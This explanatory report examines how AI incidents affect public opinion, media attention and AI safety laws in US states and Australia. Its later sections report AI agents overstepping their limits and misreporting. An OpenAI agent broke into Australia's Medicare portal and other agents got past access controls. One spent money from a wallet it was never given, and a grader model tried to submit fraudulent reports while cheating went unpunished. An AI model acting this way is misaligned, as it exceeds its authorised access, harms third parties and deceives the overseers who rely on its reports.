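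Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes one of AP-NORC's respondents, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he mentioned *The Terminator* when he turned to the idea of machines out of control. In Pew's February survey, about one in ten adults named robots or science fiction as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. For them, news of a real failure may confirm a picture they already had, as the story about Facebook's bots did for many of its readers.

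The polls suggest that concerns about jobs are a cause of the recent rise in worry about AI, and that party affiliation is a cause of the widening differences between groups. Incidents may affect which dangers people mention, but there is little sign that they have changed how many people are worried. Public warnings by experts and executives may also have raised concern. Brauner and colleagues cite researchers who argue that experts' statements can raise awareness of risks such as extinction without any incident. Many of the people who heard such warnings in September 2026 seem to have taken them seriously, since only 26% of those in Politico's poll dismissed them as marketing.

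### What people know about AI companies

Awareness of AI has grown quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults had heard a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44%. Pew's measure of concern barely changed between August 2024 and June 2026, so hearing more about chatbots didn't make the country as a whole more worried.

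Knowledge of the companies is much patchier. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies on a list they had heard of:

| Company | Share of registered voters who had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Google and Amazon | 96% each |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Nvidia | 54% |
| Anthropic | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 42% |
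| xAI | 15% |
| Moros (invented for the survey) | 1.8% |

A quarter of voters did not recognise the name of the company behind ChatGPT, and 85% did not recognise xAI. The xAI figure is more striking because regulators in London and Brussels had opened investigations over images from xAI's chatbot only two months before. Many of the 85% presumably knew Grok or Elon Musk, so the figure doesn't measure awareness of the scandal. It does show that a poll question about "xAI's image incident" would miss people who knew the story by another name.

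These figures probably overstate public awareness, because people recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall one, and registered voters are likely to follow the news more closely than other adults. Awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among voters with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high school education or less, and 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. An incident at Anthropic would start with a smaller and more educated audience than one at Google.

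Fewer than 2% of respondents claimed to know Moros, a company that didn't exist, although pollsters worry that people will claim to have heard of anything. A poll could test awareness of AI incidents in the same way, by listing real ones alongside an invented one. Pollsters can also ask about recent AI events directly. When Reuters did, 69% said they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown, but some of them may have seen only a headline.

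People can also know of a danger but give it little priority. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name AI. The poll predates the break-in, but given this gap, a frightening incident could convince many more voters that extinction is likely without changing how anyone votes.

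### Experiments on reading about a failure

Polls can't isolate the effect of an incident, because people who hear about one differ from those who don't. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, accounts for how often people encounter AI news when testing whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI. But even a strong link between news and worry wouldn't show which causes the other, since worried people may read more about AI. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment that randomly assigns some people to read about a failure.

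*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 kinds of failure. Each participant read one randomly assigned scenario, which either described only how someone used an AI system or also explained how the system failed. Participants who read about a failure judged how likely it was to happen in the real world. Both groups described a possible consequence, estimated its likelihood and answered questions about who should deal with the harm.

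The design can show which harms people don't think of until someone describes them. It is less suited to measuring a change in general opinion, because the researchers asked how participants felt about AI before anyone had read a scenario. The failures were also hypothetical, and readers may react differently to a real event with a named victim and a famous company. The experiment also leaves out the repeated coverage that Kasperson and colleagues thought would strengthen belief. Participants read the scenario and answered questions in the same survey, so their answers can't show whether any effect lasts.

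The Engagious focus groups heard about a real incident, the Hugging Face break-in, but participants were not randomly assigned, so the results can't be used to estimate the size of any effect. No published experiment seems to have shown a national sample a report of one of these real incidents and measured their concern again weeks later.

Such a study would need three groups: one that reads an accurate report of the incident, one that reads a report of similar length about something else, and one that reads about AI without any failure. The last group matters because any article about AI might remind people of worries they already have. Surveying everyone again a month later would show whether the effect had faded, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would suggest. Annenberg is well placed to try this because it kept 93% of its respondents from one survey to the next and recorded their views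 before OpenAI admitted to the break-in.

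## When public attention turns into law

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, but Congress has passed no law that sets safety standards for the most powerful systems. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to report serious incidents. Public alarm over a particular failure did little to produce those laws, and the governor of Illinois signed the last of them four days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. In Australia, however, an agent's breach of a government website led to plans for an AI regulator less than seven weeks after the public learned of the breach.

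### Support without pressure

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, given a choice between mandatory safety standards for advanced AI and no regulation, 78% of likely US voters preferred the standards and 8% preferred no regulation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

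The institute's wording probably increased support for standards. The option with standards promised to keep AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the option without them made users solely responsible for illegal acts. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

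But support creates so little pressure mainly because people can tell a pollster they favour a law without giving anything up. Legislators care more about whether voters would reward or punish them over it. In Jain's poll that spring, only 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, so a legislator who ignored the 78% could expect to lose few votes.

The majority doesn't agree on who should act, either. In the Fox News poll, 51% wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, 54% said the same of the technology industry, and 39% said so of state governments. Voters split almost evenly on whether the US should coordinate with other countries. A legislator could reasonably conclude that people want action on AI but have no particular bill in mind.

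Organised groups can make up for voters' lack of interest. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. AI companies have much more to gain or lose from a reporting law than any single voter. A bill can pass with little public attention if the companies accept it, but its supporters need organisations of their own if the companies oppose it.

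### Problems, proposals and politics

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known account of how new laws come about. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis. In the second, specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for years. The third is politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the national mood. A new law becomes likely when all three meet in a short "policy window", usually because someone with a proposal has been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

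Birkland's focusing events belong to what Kingdon calls the problem stream. In Kingdon's theory, most of them don't lead to new laws because a problem also needs a ready proposal and political support. When Tay failed, nobody had a bill about chatbots ready. After the Exxon Valdez spill, by contrast, Congress could return to drafts from its earlier attempts at an oil pollution law.

Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the fact, because anyone can identify a policy window once a law has passed. But the theory also implies that a proposal should usually be older than the event credited with turning it into law, and comparing dates can test this.

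People other than politicians can start the debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* examines who wrote opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. The researchers found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations ten, while the other four had authors from both industry and universities. None of the politicians' articles dealt with long-term or existential risk, and most did not make any risk part of their main argument.

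A few people can have a large effect on a debate this small. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles about long-term risk. Computer scientists were the largest group of academics but wrote none of the eleven.

The Swedish study suggests that academics supplied much of the argument about risk before politicians took it up, and something similar happened in the United States. The study can't settle whether the media lead politicians or follow them, because it didn't compare news coverage with what politicians did. Newspapers choose which opinion articles to print, and a politician can influence policy without writing one. Swedish politicians also had less reason to write about AI law, since the European Union was drafting it.

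### Three state laws with a common ancestor

The American reporting laws go back to SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the May 2023 statement on extinction, so experts who had warned about AI had a direct way to influence the draft. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of academics for advice instead.

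The experts' final report, in June 2025, recommended a system for reporting failures. On 9 July Wiener expanded a newer bill, SB 53, to include one, and he credited the report. Grok had praised Hitler the day before, but the bill was about mass casualties and loss of control rather than offensive posts.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar history. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025 with many of the aims of SB 1047, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The legislature passed it in June. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* dates California's law to September 2025 and New York's to December. In between, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's text closer to California's.

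Illinois then used both laws as models for SB 315. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The bill's main addition to the earlier laws was a yearly audit by an independent third party.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
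|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Earlier texts | SB 1047 and the experts' report | Resembled SB 1047, then moved closer to SB 53 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

Sources disagree about when the Illinois law starts. Dougherty gives 1 January 2028, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins explains that the law takes effect in 2027 but some duties, including the audits, begin a year later. Incident reporting may be one of the later duties, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives 2028 as its start.

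Senator Mary Edly-Allen, one of the law's two Illinois sponsors, argued from expert warnings. The Illinois Senate Democrats quote her as wanting safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The other sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, said the harms were not theoretical and mentioned an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility. He used these incidents to defend a text that other states had already written, much as Stuart Russell had used Sydney in the U.S. Senate.

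Existing drafts therefore explain these laws best. The first draft took its subject from expert warnings, and incidents later provided examples. Organisations then took the text from state to state. The Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, also helped shape the Illinois bill, according to Dougherty. SB 315 didn't depend on public anger because the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported it. An OpenAI representative told senators that Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction.

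### Australia's Medicare portal

The breach in Australia shows what a reporting deadline could change. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November:

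| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
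| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it | 97 |

Some early reports gave the wrong date. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the breach on 18 July, a month too late. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* gives 18 June, which fits the documents if the date is in American time.

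Reporting deadlines usually run from the moment a company discovers an incident. If a 72-hour rule had covered this breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Under a 15-day rule, the report would have been due 14 days earlier than it was made. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before the company recorded the breach. Better monitoring could have reduced the total delay more than a deadline, if someone had acted on the alerts.

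Reports can also be delayed after they arrive. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where no one read the message for almost 36 hours. The news then took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. His complaint was justified, but about two weeks of the delay in telling the public came after the email arrived. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

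The American laws would probably not have required a report. SB 53 covers catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, and the government found no sign that the agent had reached personal information. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, although the state must publish anonymised summaries. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that those reports go to authorities, not the public.

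Officials reacted strongly to a breach that did little damage. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the data "not particularly sensitive" but described the incident as "a warning" about technology without safeguards, a description close to the definition of signal value. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies, including a suggested criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

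Australia's Parliament has not yet passed a law requiring AI breach reporting, and plans for one may be less firm than the headlines suggest. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, presents mandatory reporting as settled. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" it, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

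The case fits both Birkland and Kingdon well. The public learned of the breach from the prime minister himself, five days after his office did. The government was already planning AI laws, and the breach gave ministers a reason to strengthen them. The day after the announcement, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that the laws, due from 2027, might include mandatory reporting of breaches.

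| | Medicare portal breach |
|---|---|
| Who reported first | OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September 2026; Albanese told the public on 24 September |
| Days until general news carried it | None after Albanese's announcement; 97 after the breach |
| What carried it there | The prime minister's announcement, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive |
| Share of the public known to have heard of it | No known poll |
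| What officials did | A review, and plans for a regulator, penalties and new criminal law |

### Nineteen disclosures

OpenAI began regularly publishing its agents' failures after reporters uncovered one it had not disclosed. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 7 September that the company had confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters wrote about it. OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, in which a model does something its developer did not authorise or want. Nine days later it published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports.

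*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at 19 incidents as of 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. One agent had gotten around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports.

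Downs would disagree with Kasperson and colleagues about whether a series like this informs the public or tires it, and nobody seems to have tested the question on OpenAI's disclosures. General news outlets covered the first batch, including in an Associated Press story that ABC News published as *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), and Fortune was still covering new cases a month later. That is too little to establish a trend. A researcher could count the stories and searches that followed each batch, though later batches might also get less attention because they were less serious.

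Reporting failures on a page that a company updates regularly doesn't help a story spread, because journalists favor unexpected events and the page makes failure look routine. OpenAI did not name the government whose hospital data its agent took, so reporters had no minister to ask for comment. The Medicare breach was a similar failure, but it had a named victim that could hold a press conference, and it became international news.

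Engineers and regulators can learn more from a series of incidents than from one famous case, because a series reveals patterns. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some answers correct even though the agent had broken in to get them. Yoshua Bengio had suggested in September that this kind of mistake helped cause the Hugging Face break-in, since a grader that misses cheating rewards it.

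The disclosures probably do tire casual readers, but a state can act on a report that most of its residents never read. Alabama's attorney general, for example, cited an OpenAI blog post in his subpoena. The greater problem is that OpenAI decides what to publish. California alleges in its lawsuit that the company privately acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure and the number of incidents on OpenAI's public list may count different things, but nobody outside the company can tell how complete the list is.

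### AI in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 tested whether AI mattered to voters. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

Voters could care about jobs, data centres, and children's use of chatbots without having heard of any particular incident. Polls had found the clearest rise in worry about the first two. The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had probably made chatbots and children an easier subject to campaign on. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't appear among the main campaign themes, although it had been in the news all summer and some candidates may well have mentioned it.

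AI seems to have changed few election results. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the low priority voters gave AI in Jain's poll. Ballot measures are a natural exception because voters decide on the question itself and don't have to weigh it against the economy or a party label.

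The election could still lead to a law. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Transformer reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while the industry's groups did badly, and judged strong legislation much more likely as a result. Politicians notice which groups can help or hurt them, even when most voters are thinking about something else. In Kingdon's terms, the politics changed when the proposals already existed. President Trump would still have to sign any bill.

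### Hasty law and badly aimed law

Some scholars think legislators should give less weight to public alarm. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which people judge a risk by how easily they remember examples of it. Publicity makes examples easier to remember, so publicity and alarm increase each other until officials spend heavily on a small danger and neglect larger ones. Sceptics of AI regulation add that rules made too early would slow medical research, deprive people of cheap expert advice and help China catch up.

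The American reporting laws weren't rushed. More than a year and a half passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, with a veto and an expert report in between. The charge of haste fits Australia better. The government there accepted the idea of a new criminal offence less than seven weeks after announcing a breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor. It has also kept the full review secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the offence would address what went wrong. The legislation isn't due until 2027, so a slower process could still fix this.

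Laws can also be hard to carry out. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the Illinois law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who supported the Illinois law, said its audits would check only whether a company had followed its own safety framework. A company could therefore pass with a framework that left its models dangerous.

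The criticism that laws target the wrong failures is more serious, but public attention isn't always the cause. The state laws' definition of an incident came from experts who were worried about catastrophes, so the laws would miss most of the failures that have actually happened. Lawmakers who had studied the Medicare breach might have required reports of any unauthorised access to someone else's computers, however little damage it did. Attention to a real incident can help lawmakers cover failures they would otherwise miss, but it can also lead them to write a law too narrow to cover the next failure if it is very different.
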